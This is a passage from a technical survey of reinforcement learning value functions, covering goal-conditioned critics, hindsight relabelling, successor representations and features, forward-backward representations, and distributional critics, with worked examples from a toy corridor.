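Differences in scale make the imbalance worse. If every food reward were ten times as large, the food error and the food multiplier would both grow tenfold, so their effect on the shared layers would be 100 times as large. A designer can prevent this by dividing each head's reward by its typical size during training. The agent must then multiply each estimate by the same size before adding the estimates together, or it will pursue a different total reward.

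The scales may also change during training, which shifts the targets. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) limit this problem for a single reward by updating the reward scale and the target networks at the same time. With many heads, each would need its own scale.

The evidence on interference is mixed. MacGlashan and colleagues needed a method to handle conflicts between component heads, but in Liu and colleagues' Procgen study, separate heads for different game levels helped the critic. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) presents high-capacity value functions as an efficient way to learn many tasks, which suggests that larger networks may reduce the problem. Giving each value function its own network would remove interference, but compute and memory for all the layers, not just the last one, would grow with the number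 of value functions.

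## Value functions that take the goal as an input

A critic with separate heads covers only the goals listed before training, because each goal needs its own output. If the network takes the goal as an input along with the state, it can return a value for any goal that fits its input format, including goals that never came up in training. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) named this kind of network a UVFA. The idea of training one agent for many goals is older, and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. The extra input can be something other than a goal, and a later section covers agents that take the weight of their exploration bonus instead.

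A UVFA, written V(s, g), estimates the value of state s under the best policy for goal g. In the simplest case a goal is itself a state. Entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the sum, and everything else gives 0. For any single goal this is a general value function, so Schaul and colleagues describe a UVFA as an infinite Horde. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor has these goal values:

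| Start | Goal K | Goal D | Goal F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| K | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | – | 1 |

A goal one step away is worth 1, and each further step multiplies the value by 0.9. K is worth 0 from D because the agent can't step left.

A UVFA stores the three columns in one function instead of as three outputs from separate heads, so training on goal D also changes its estimates for goal F. Its accuracy on a new goal depends on how well it generalises from the goals it was trained on.

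### Two architectures

The concatenated architecture joins the state and the goal into one long input for an ordinary network. The two-stream architecture uses two networks. One turns the state into a list of n numbers, φ(s), the other turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g), and a simple function, usually a dot product, combines them:

V(s, g) = φ(s)·ψ(g)

In the corridor, one number per state and one per goal are almost enough. Let φ be 1 for A, 1.11 for K and 1.23 for D, and let ψ be 1 for K, 0.9 for D and 0.81 for F. Then V(K, F) = 1.11 × 0.81 ≈ 0.9, which is correct. The critic could have computed this without ever pairing K with F, because the same product rule implies it from V(A, D) = 0.9, V(A, F) = 0.81 and V(K, D) = 1.

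The same pattern gives V(D, K) = 1.23 × 1 = 1.23, although the agent can never get from D to K. With two numbers for each state and two for each goal, the network could fit the whole table, but it would need training data on (D, K), the pair that breaks the pattern.

### Learning from a Horde or from its own estimates

Schaul and colleagues trained two-stream UVFAs in two ways. The first starts with a Horde:

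1. Train one demon for each training goal, and enter the demons' estimates in a table with a row for each observed state and a column for each goal.
2. Factorise the table by finding a list of n numbers for every row and column whose dot products come close to the entries.
3. Train one network to produce each row's list from the state, and the other to produce each column's list from the goal.

In a small grid world where the researchers supplied the exact values, training was about ten times faster when they factorised the values first than when they trained both networks directly on the values.

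The second way is direct bootstrapping. It takes a random past transition and a random goal, and applies Q-learning:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α[r_g + γ_g max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]

Here r_g is the reward for goal g, and γ_g is 0 at the goal and the usual discount factor elsewhere. This avoids using the Horde but combines all three parts of the deadly triad, and Schaul and colleagues found that it easily became unstable. They replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two lists, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

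Their tests score a policy from 0% for random moves to 100% for optimal ones. In the hardest test, the UVFA learned exact values for goals in three rooms of a four-room grid and then had to reach goals in the fourth. It scored 24%, give or take 8 points, which is better than chance but far from reliable, even though the training data included the fourth room's cells as starting states. The UVFA did better when new goals were scattered among familiar ones. With direct bootstrapping, it generalised well after training on about a quarter of all state–goal pairs, though it never reached 100%.

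In Ms. Pac-Man, each pellet was a goal. Schaul and colleagues trained 150 demons and built a UVFA from 29 of them. For five other pellets, the UVFA's value maps looked much like those of the demons trained on those pellets, but the paper gives no score for this comparison. A UVFA is also a good starting point for further training. In another grid world, a UVFA that had already learned some goals needed about 1,000 samples to do well on new ones, compared with 100,000 when training from scratch.

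### Relabelling failures as successes

Direct bootstrapping needs the agent to reach its goals sometimes, which may never happen when the only reward is at the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solved this by changing the goal afterwards. Suppose we tell the agent to reach F, but from K it turns back to A and runs out of time. Every reward for goal F was 0, but if we replay the step from K to A with A as the goal, it earns a reward of 1. The replay is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses, not how the environment responds. It requires off-policy learning because the agent wasn't trying to reach A.

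The method stores each transition with its original goal and again with one or more goals that the agent reached. In one test task, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A deep Q-network solved this for up to 13 bits without the relabelled copies and up to 50 bits with them. At 40 bits there are more than a trillion states, so a random search would almost never find the target.

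Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling, but learned all three almost perfectly with it. The best replay goals were four or eight states from later in the same episode. Relabelling helped even when only one goal mattered. When rewards were based on the distance to the goal, the arm failed at every task, partly because the penalty for moving the box the wrong way could teach it not to touch the box. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

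Relabelling can also make goal values too high. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this hindsight bias. Suppose that stepping right from K drops the agent through a trapdoor half the time, which ends the episode. The true V(K, F) is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the critic learns about F only from episodes that ended there, its training data for F include no falls, and it estimates 0.9. Replaying episodes with their original goal as well adds some failures to that data. If the agent always aimed for F and we relabel each episode once with its final state, every success counts twice for F and every failure once, so the estimate is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

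In Schroecker and Isbell's grid world, an agent trained with relabelling took a short path along a cliff where it could randomly slip over the edge. Schroecker and Isbell avoid the bias by estimating how likely the agent is to reach each goal and combining these estimates with ordinary TD updates. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) derives a similar bias for contrastive methods, which learn by comparing goals the agent reached with random ones. If failure ends the episode and the method relabels only with states from before the failure, the learned values are too high.

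### What a goal value leaves out

The corridor's table gives each state's value for each goal, but it doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. An agent that steps right from A could be heading for K, D or F, and the table is the same in all three cases. An engineer can log the goal, because another part of the system has to supply it as an input. To learn why that goal was chosen, the engineer has to examine whatever chose it, such as a user, a planner or a random sampler. Schaul and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of where goals come from.

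An observer who can't see that input has to infer the goal from behaviour. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) infers the goal from an expert's demonstrations and then gives it to a goal-conditioned agent. The inference has to account for some goals being harder to reach than others.

A goal value also leaves out any rewards or penalties on the way to the goal. V(K, F) is 0.9 whether or not entering D gives a shock. If we know the rewards, we can rebuild the ordinary value of A as 10 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 = 6.3, but this works only because every goal in the corridor has the same best policy. At the fork between food and water, moving is worth 0.9 for each goal. Multiplying both by 10 and adding them gives 18, which is the same mistake HRA makes. Goal values under one fixed policy, which Schroecker and Isbell distinguish from a UVFA's, don't have this problem.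 A later section covers the separate difficulties of chaining goal values through a subgoal such as K.

### Deciding what counts as reaching a goal

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data alone. It has 85 datasets from eight types of environment, including mazes, robot arms and drawing. Its goals are complete states, so nobody has to label anything. But if the task is only to put a cube in a certain place, the goal also specifies the robot's joint angles and gripper position.

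In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) measured how much this choice lowers the success rate. Their method adds an input that marks which variables count towards success. It raised average success across five learning algorithms from 24.5% to 55.0% on OGBench's robot-arm tasks. Success reached 60.6% when goals contained only the variables relevant to the task, but someone had to choose those variables before training. In a simple maze, where the state contains little besides the agent's position, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%.

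*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) acknowledges that some tasks are hard to express as goals. "Reach the food with as few shocks as possible" doesn't name a state of the corridor.

### One goal input or 512 heads

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, compared the two designs on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. They defined 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. Their network, LEO, has a set of outputs for each goal and updates all of them on every transition. This slowed training by 34% compared with learning one goal at a time. A UVFA-style network trained by relabelling every transition with all 512 goals was 264 times slower than LEO.

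LEO had a higher average success rate than the goal-input agents and did better on many hard goals, but it did worse on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute the worse results on easy goals to LEO's shared layers, which are used for all 512 goals, whereas a network that receives the goal as an input can use all its layers for that goal. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse than a goal-input agent with relabelling. LEO's estimates also often diverged until the researchers limited them to between 0 and 1.

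The best agents combined both designs. A goal-input network on its own never learned to collect coal. When the two networks trained together, LEO learned early on to collect coal occasionally, and the goal-input network learned a strong policy from those successes. LEO's heads still require a finite list of goals, so for a continuous maze the researchers had to round each target to a point on a grid.

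### Errors on particular goals

Generalisation can fail when two states look similar but the agent must travel far to get from one to the other. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary networks gave high values to maze positions just across a wall from the goal. They reduced this error with a two-stream network that learns the value as a negative distance between φ(s) and ψ(g). The full method, which also uses a hierarchical policy, did best on 20 of the 22 OGBench datasets they tried.

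An average success rate can hide such errors. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained the same agent 20 times on an empty 8 × 8 grid. Average success was 44%, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 67%. Sampling goals near the edges more often barely changed this. A check that needs little computation predicted most of the failures. It counts how many of the cells next to a goal lead the agent into it. When at most half of them did, success at that goal was usually low.

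An agent could also decline goals for which its value estimates are unreliable. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, estimate this uncertainty with one trained network and one fixed random network. In tests where agents had to reject tasks they couldn't do, the method performed as well as large ensembles of value functions while using much less computation.

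### Longer tasks

One way to handle distant goals is to add options, like those in OaK, as another input. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) uses one function to value each option for each goal, and another to value each action within an option. The training method extends the factorisation of Schaul and colleagues to tables with three or four dimensions. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, the agent reached goals in a fourth room in fewer steps than an ordinary UVFA, though the comparison used only three unseen goals. The extra values show which option suits a goal, but the goal still has to come from outside the value functions.

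Another approach changes the order of training. In one-step TD learning, an estimate for a goal 1,024 steps away depends on a chain of 1,023 other estimates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) cuts the chain to 10 by repeatedly splitting each recorded path in half and training on the short pieces before the long ones. On a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, the method succeeded 93% of the time, but only 18% when trained on the long pieces first.

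It averaged 64% across five of OGBench's hardest long tasks, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. It reached 100% on one puzzle but only 5% on a task with eight cubes, where a hierarchical method scored 15%. It assumes that actions have predictable results, so it would need changes for a corridor with a trapdoor that opens at random.

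## Successor representations: value split by where reward is collected

A table of goal values comes close to showing where an agent collects its reward, but each goal has its own policy. If one policy applies to every column, the table becomes an exact record of the places a value comes from. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this record as the successor representation. Its entry M(s, x) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state x when the agent starts in s and follows its policy:

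M(s, x) = E[1(s₁ = x) + γ1(s₂ = x) + γ²1(s₃ = x) + …]

Here 1(s₁ = x) equals 1 if the first state the agent enters is x, and 0 otherwise. Each column is a general value function whose signal is a visit to one state, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes. In the corridor, where the agent always steps right, the entries are:

| Start | Visits to K | Visits to D | Visits to F |
|---|---|---|---|
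| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers match the corridor's goal values because there is only one policy to follow. If the agent could turn back in K and always did, M(A, F) would drop to 0, and M(A, K) would rise to 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26 because the agent would enter K repeatedly. The goal values from A would still be 0.81 for F and 1 for K, since they assume the best policy for each goal and count only the first arrival.

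### From visits to value

Let r(x) be the expected reward for entering state x. The agent enters exactly one state on each step, so we can write every reward as a sum over states in which all terms but one are zero. Putting that sum into the return gives

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σₓ 1(sₜ₊₁ = x) r(x)] = Σₓ M(s, x) r(x)

or V = Mr in matrix form. For A, this is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3, of which −1.8 comes from D and 8.1 from F.

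Papers differ on whether to count the current state as a visit. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, count visits from the next state onward, which suits the corridor because its rewards are for entering a cell. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, also count the current state, so their M(A, A) would be 1.

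The agent can learn M by TD learning, with a separate error for each column:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

Starting from zeros with α = 1, the row for A develops as follows.

| After episode | K | D | F | Value of A from Mr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 6.3 |

The last column repeats the values that the ordinary critic learned in the first section. Blier and colleagues show that the two methods give the same values whenever both use tables. But bootstrapping now passes back a list of places instead of a sum. After the second episode, A looks bad because its row includes the shock in D but not yet the food in F.

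Learning M also doesn't require any reward, because every step ends in some state. If the food reward doubles after training, the value of A becomes 14.4 as soon as r is updated, while the ordinary critic would need three more walks to update A's value.

Each entry still combines the probability and timing of visits, so an entry of 0.9 can mean a certain visit on the second step or a 90% chance of a visit on the first. M also doesn't show which visits happen together. If the agent at the fork picks each path half the time, the entries for food and water are both 0.5. An agent with an even chance of getting both or neither could have the same entries.

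### A table of place by kind

Reward components show what kind of reward the agent expects, and M shows where it expects to receive it. If we know how much of each kind every state gives, we can combine the two. The share of kind i collected in state x is M(s, x) rᵢ(x). With an extra +1 of food in K, the table for A is:

| | K | D | F | Total by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
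| Shock | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Total by place | 1 | −1.8 | 8.1 | 7.3 |

The right-hand column contains the component values, and the bottom row contains the split by place. Neither determines the cells in the middle.

The critic can compute this table for any starting state from M and the lists of rewards, so it doesn't have to store every table. With 1,000 states and three kinds of reward, the full set of tables would have 3 million entries, while M and the three lists have 1,003,000.

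The two splits also need different labels. Splitting a value by place with M requires a way to tell states apart, but it can use the total reward. If F gave 10 of food and −2 of shock at once, F's share would correctly be 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, but separating the food from the shock would require a labelled reward.

### Successor features

In 2017, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the successor representation. They write the expected reward for a transition as a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of those features under a policy, so the action value is

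Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

The agent learns ψ by TD learning, using each feature in place of the reward. Both splits are special cases that differ only in the choice of φ.

| Features φ | Weights w | ψ for A | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| one for each of K, D and F | 0, −2, 10 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | place |
| food reward, shock reward | 1, 1 | 8.1, −1.8 | kind |
| total reward | 1 | 6.3 | neither |

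The last row is an ordinary critic. Barreto and colleagues use the same observation to show that the formula can represent any reward, since the reward itself can be a feature. They also note that a table needs no more features than there are rewarded transitions. In the corridor, we could therefore drop the column for K without changing any value.

Changing w also lets an agent reuse policies it has already learned, which a later section covers.

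### When the features can't express the reward

Developers often fix the features before they know the reward. The usual method then finds the weights that best fit the reward, but it loses any part of the reward that the features can't express.

Suppose the corridor's only features are a constant 1 and the cell's position, which is 1 for K, 2 for D and 3 for F. The fitted reward has to lie on a straight line. If the agent enters each cell equally often, the best fit is:

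| | K | D | F | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −2 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Fitted reward | −2.33 | 2.67 | 7.67 | 6.28 |

The value of A is almost correct, but the sources are wrong. K now appears to carry a penalty, and the shock in D appears to be a reward. The errors show up in K's value, which is 9.57 instead of 7.

In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) worked out which features give the best average performance on rewards not known in advance. The same features were best for three types of task: reaching a random goal, collecting random rewards spread over all states, and collecting a few random rewards or penalties.

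When results are predictable and γ is close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of the successor matrix plus its time-reversed counterpart. These are the patterns over states that the sum stretches most, and they capture broad differences between distant regions. A γ near 0 favours features that capture fine local detail.

The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. The paper also proves that the average Bellman error across tasks, a common measure of training error, depends only on the number of independent features, so a developer can't use it to choose between two feature sets with the same number of independent features.

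### Size and dependence on one policy

The full successor matrix M has 10,000 entries for 100 states and a trillion for a million states. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the original table hasn't scaled to large state spaces, but successor features and successor models have. Successor models turn M into a probability distribution over future states.

M also depends on the policy. If the agent starts turning back in K, the rows for A and K both become wrong, even though the corridor hasn't changed. A change in the environment can also make M wrong. If someone locks the door into D, M(A, F) stays at 0.81 until the agent has walked into the door and the correction has spread back to A. Updating r fixes the values after a change in reward, but not after a change in the policy or the environment.

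### Continuous states and forward-backward representations

A robot's joint angles almost never take exactly the same values twice, so a column for each state would record almost no visits. The successor measure instead gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend in any region of states. Blier and colleagues derived TD updates for it that work with neural networks. The network takes a start state and a target state and estimates how often the agent will visit the target, relative to how often the target appears in the training data.

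Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, extended this from one policy to a whole family, with a forward network F and a backward network B. Each returns a list of d numbers. A further list z, also of length d, selects the policy π_z, which takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. The method has three steps:

1. Without any rewards, train F and B so that F(s, a, z)·B(x) matches the successor measure of π_z, relative to how often x occurs in the data.
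2. Once there is a reward, compute z as the average of r(x)B(x) over the data.
3. Follow π_z.

If F and B are exact, the policy's action value for the new reward is the average of F(s, a, z)·B(x) r(x) over the data. F doesn't depend on x, so this equals F(s, a, z)·z. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, which makes it optimal.

This avoids the double counting at the fork between food and water. Adding two targets' B lists gives one z, which selects a single policy, and F predicts that policy's visits. When Touati and Ollivier combined two equally good targets this way, the agent went to the nearer one.

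Value can still be split by place, since F(s, a, z)·B(x) r(x) gives the contribution of each state x in the data. Computing this split requires B and the reward r. Knowing z alone isn't enough, because the rewards from all states are already summed in it.

A small d makes the record less precise. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and its value map was blurrier than with d = 75. Any part of the reward uncorrelated with B counts as 0, so a narrow strip of shocks could disappear from the values. With the best d, the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals, including in a version of Ms. Pac-Man with 148 target positions.

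### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work uses these methods for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues a new reward without further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the leading methods all use either successor measures or successor features. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one advantage of successor measures is that they don't need a separate objective for learning the basic features.

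The approach now works on physical robots. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) argues that earlier zero-shot methods worked poorly on complex bodies because unguided exploration rarely produced useful movements. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses recordings of human motion to guide the training of a real humanoid robot. People can then give the robot a reward function, a target pose or a movement to copy without retraining it. *CrossBFM* (2026) uses one space of behaviours for different humanoid bodies.

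Despite these successes, F and B may be inexact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state–action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. With a smaller d, the error in the optimal action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

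Training is also circular, because F has to predict the visits of policies that F itself determines. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard convergence proof therefore doesn't apply, though this doesn't prove that training fails. In a test with only three states, clear errors remained after 100,000 training steps.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only the visits of the policy that collected the data. In the three-state test, its errors fell to one ten-millionth or less. It scored higher on average than the original method in eight of ten benchmark domains, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The score rose from 246 to 645 for a four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 for a walking one. On a task with a single cube, it scored 3, while a method that learns distances to goals scored 30.

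One-step FB is more stable, but its estimates describe the policy that produced the data, even though it uses them to choose better actions than those in the data. If the data came from a robot wandering at random, the split by place shows where a wandering robot would collect the reward, which may not be where the new policy collects it.

Other papers keep the family of policies and add to it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) proposes an adaptation step that searches the family for a better policy once the reward is known. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends successor measures to hierarchical tasks, and notes that methods conditioned on a fixed goal don't explicitly represent this hierarchy.

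### The same matrix with and without the key

The agent walks from A through K and D to F in both versions of the corridor, with the key and without it, so M is the same in both. The entry for K is 1 and the reward at K is 0, so K's share of A's value is 1 × 0 = 0, whether or not the key matters.

M does show that the agent's route to the food goes through K. For a policy that enters K at most once, γM(A, K)M(K, F) is the part of M(A, F) that comes from visits to F after K. Here it is 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is all of M(A, F), so the agent never reaches the food without going through K first. But D passes the same check, and so would any empty piece of floor along the route.

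The matrix summarises the paths the agent takes under its policy. It can't be used to determine whether the agent could reach the food without visiting K, because that depends on what would happen on other paths, such as when someone carries the agent past the key. A later section covers tests of this kind.

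## Distributional critics record the spread of returns, not their sources

The critics described so far have several outputs because they split a value by kind of reward, by goal or by place. A distributional critic also has many outputs, but they describe how likely each total return is, not which rewards make it up.

### From an average to a distribution

An ordinary critic estimates the average return. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued for learning the whole probability distribution instead. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, it obeys the distributional Bellman equation:

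Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′, a′)

Here =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Averaging both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation.

Nothing in the corridor is random, so K's return is always 7. Suppose instead that the food is there on only half the walks, and the agent can't tell in advance. From D the return is then 0 or 10 with equal chance. To get K's distribution, we multiply each of these by 0.9 and subtract 2 for the shock, which gives −2 or 7. An ordinary critic would learn only the average, 2.5.

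Bellemare and colleagues stress that the spread of returns comes from chance in the environment and the policy. It doesn't measure uncertainty in the critic's estimate, so more training won't make it disappear.

### Fixed bins and movable quantiles

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so the critic needs a simplified one. C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, uses 51 fixed returns from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart, and the network outputs a probability for each. An update has four steps:

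1. Take the 51 probabilities for the next state and its best action, meaning the one with the highest average return.
2. Move each fixed return z to r + γz.
3. Most of the moved returns now lie between two fixed ones, so split each probability between its two neighbours, with more going to the nearer one.
4. Train the network towards the resulting probabilities.

For K, the return of 7 falls halfway between 6.8 and 7.2, so each of them gets half its probability.

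Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, did the reverse by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. If the critic has four outputs, each stands for a quarter of the probability and settles at the middle of its quarter. For example, training pulls the top output up with weight 7/8 when a sampled target is higher and down with weight 1/8 when one is lower, and the two pulls balance where 7/8 of the returns are below it. This method doesn't need a range of returns chosen in advance.

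| Critic | Outputs for K | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Component values | food 4.5, shock −2 | 2.5 |
| C51 | 50% at −2, 25% at 6.8, 25% at 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Four quantiles | −2, −2, 7, 7 | 2.5 |

Distributional critics made agents much better at Atari games. Across 57 games, C51's median score was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, and the quantile method raised the median by 33 percentage points, to 211%. Both methods still choose the action with the highest average return, so the benefit comes from better learning rather than from taking risk into account when choosing actions. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the extra predictions give the network more to learn from.

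They also found a weakness similar to drQ's tie at the fork. If one action always yields 0 and another yields 1 or −1 with equal chance, both average 0, so the distribution one step earlier depends on how the agent breaks the tie. While the agent is learning the best policy, the distributions may therefore fail to converge even though the averages do.

### Neither record determines the other

The states below each pay out on the next step, and where there are two outcomes, they are equally likely.

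| What the state pays | Component values | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 of food | food 5, money 0 | 0 or 10 |
| 0 or 10 of money | food 0, money 5 | 0 or 10 |
| 10 of food and 10 of water, or neither | food 5, water 5 | 0 or 20 |
| 10 of food or 10 of water, never both | food 5, water 5 | 10 |
| 5 of food and 5 of water | food 5, water 5 | 10 |

The food state and the money state have identical return distributions, so a distributional critic can't distinguish them, however many outputs it has. A component critic can distinguish them with just two outputs, one for food and one for money.

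With food and water, it is instead the component critic that fails to distinguish two states. It estimates 5 for food and 5 for water in a state where the agent gets both or neither, and also in a state where it gets exactly one. A distributional critic distinguishes them because the total return varies in the first state but not in the second. The difference matters to an agent that needs both to survive, since it gets both half the time in the first state and never in the second.

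To solve this, we need the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of food and water. A separate distribution for each component, which *Momba* tests, isn't enough, because in both states food is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and so is water. Storing the component values next to the distribution of the total isn't enough either, because both are the same in the last two rows.

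### Why peaks look like causes

The two designs are easy to confuse because both replace one number with many, and the peaks of a return distribution can look like separate sources of reward. When the food is unreliable, K's distribution has one peak at −2 for walks without food and another at 7 for walks with food. The shock contributes −2 to both peaks and the food adds 9 to the upper one, so it would be misleading to label them "shock" and "food".

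Real agents produce similar peaks. In Space Invaders, Bellemare and colleagues looked at a moment when three of the actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The distributions for those actions gave substantial probability to a return of 0. This separates losing from surviving, but it doesn't divide the return by kind of reward. In Pong, the distribution had two peaks because the agent couldn't observe exactly when a point would be scored, so the peaks reflected whether the reward had already arrived.

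Neuroscientists must make the same distinction when neurons respond differently to reward. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in one region of the primate brain made a range of value predictions, from pessimistic to optimistic. The range held across different stimulus features, which is evidence against each neuron simply responding to its own feature. *Reward Bases*, by contrast, reports that some dopamine neurons track one type of reward more than another, which is closer to a component critic.

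A peak in the return distribution identifies a source when its total can arise in only one way. If a state gives a reward of either 3 from food or 10 from money on the next step, a peak at 10 means money. But the reader has to know the reward sizes, and over longer futures, different rewards can produce the same return. At a discount factor of 0.9, a return of 9 could come from a reward of 9 on the next step or a reward of 10 one step later.

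Distinct sizes are more useful for labelling single rewards. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used them to split the rewards of six Atari games. In Gopher, filling a hole earns 20 and catching a gopher earns 80, so a simple arithmetic rule can separate them, although it would assign the whole 100 to the gopher if both happened within one time step. Training must also preserve the sizes. C51 follows DQN's training regime, which clips every positive reward to 1, so its critic receives the same reward for filling a hole as for catching a gopher.

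### Splitting the distribution without labels

In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to learn both the spread of returns and their sources from the total reward alone. Their method, a predecessor of RD2 with the same first author, divides C51's outputs among two or three channels, each with its own return distribution. The network then combines these into a distribution of the total return, which is trained with C51's update.

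To combine them, the network multiplies the probabilities for every pair of channel returns and adds up the pairs with the same sum. This is correct only if the channels are independent, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases they aren't. For both food-and-water states with two outcomes, the method would combine the correct channel distributions into this:

| Total return | Both or neither | Exactly one | Computed for either state |
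|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Training compares only the total with its target, so it can favor an incorrect split. When either both rewards arrive or neither does, the network can match the distribution of the total exactly only by putting all the randomness in one channel, for instance 0 or 20 in one and always 0 in the other.

An extra training term discourages useless splits. It takes the action with the highest average return in each channel, compares the total-return distributions of those actions, and favours splits that make the distributions differ. A split that halves every reward would score zero, because the same action would be best in both channels.

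The method outperformed Rainbow, an advanced version of C51, on six Atari games with three training runs per game. Lin and colleagues chose games with several sources of reward. In Seaquest, one channel dominated when the submarine shot sharks, and the other dominated near the surface, where the submarine delivers rescued divers and refills its oxygen. An agent that followed only the shark channel soon ran out of oxygen. As with RD2's components, a person had to work out what the channels stood for.

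Lin and colleagues also tried a version that didn't assume the channels were independent, and it did worse. However, they gave its first channel only four possible returns to keep the network about the same size, so the comparison is weak evidence that dependence between channels doesn't matter.

### Learning the joint distribution

When the environment labels its rewards, the critic can learn the joint distribution directly. In *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN*, Freirich, Meir and Tamar (2018) did this with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic samples. Zhang and colleagues instead use a network that outputs 200 samples for each action, and each sample contains one return per component. For K, about half the samples should have 0 for food and −2 for shock, and the rest should have 9 for food and −2 for shock.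 Averaging the samples gives the component values, and adding up the components within each sample gives the distribution of the total.

Each target sample is the list of rewards plus γ times a sample from the next state. The maximum mean discrepancy measures how far the predicted samples are from the target samples as groups, so no prediction has to match a particular target.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in mazes that work much like the food-and-water states. In one maze, collecting a reward on one side ruled out collecting one on the other. In another, the agent collected both rewards or neither. The critic's only input was images of the maze, yet its samples closely matched the true joint distributions.

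They also built a maze where the agent had to collect enough reward of each of three colours. An agent that used the joint distribution met all three conditions much more often than agents that added or multiplied separate probabilities for each colour. The food-and-water states show why, because the chance of getting both is 50% in one state and 0% in the other, but multiplying the separate chances gives 25% for each state and adding them gives 100%.

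On Atari, the joint critic matched or beat HRA in all six games, but in several it did no better than a critic that learned only the distribution of the total. Zhang and colleagues suspect that good play in these games doesn't depend on how the rewards are correlated.

The components can also be visits to states. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, learned such a distribution in processes with three states. Unlike the successor representation, this distribution can show whether visits to food and water happen together. It also gives the return distribution for any reward that depends only on the state.

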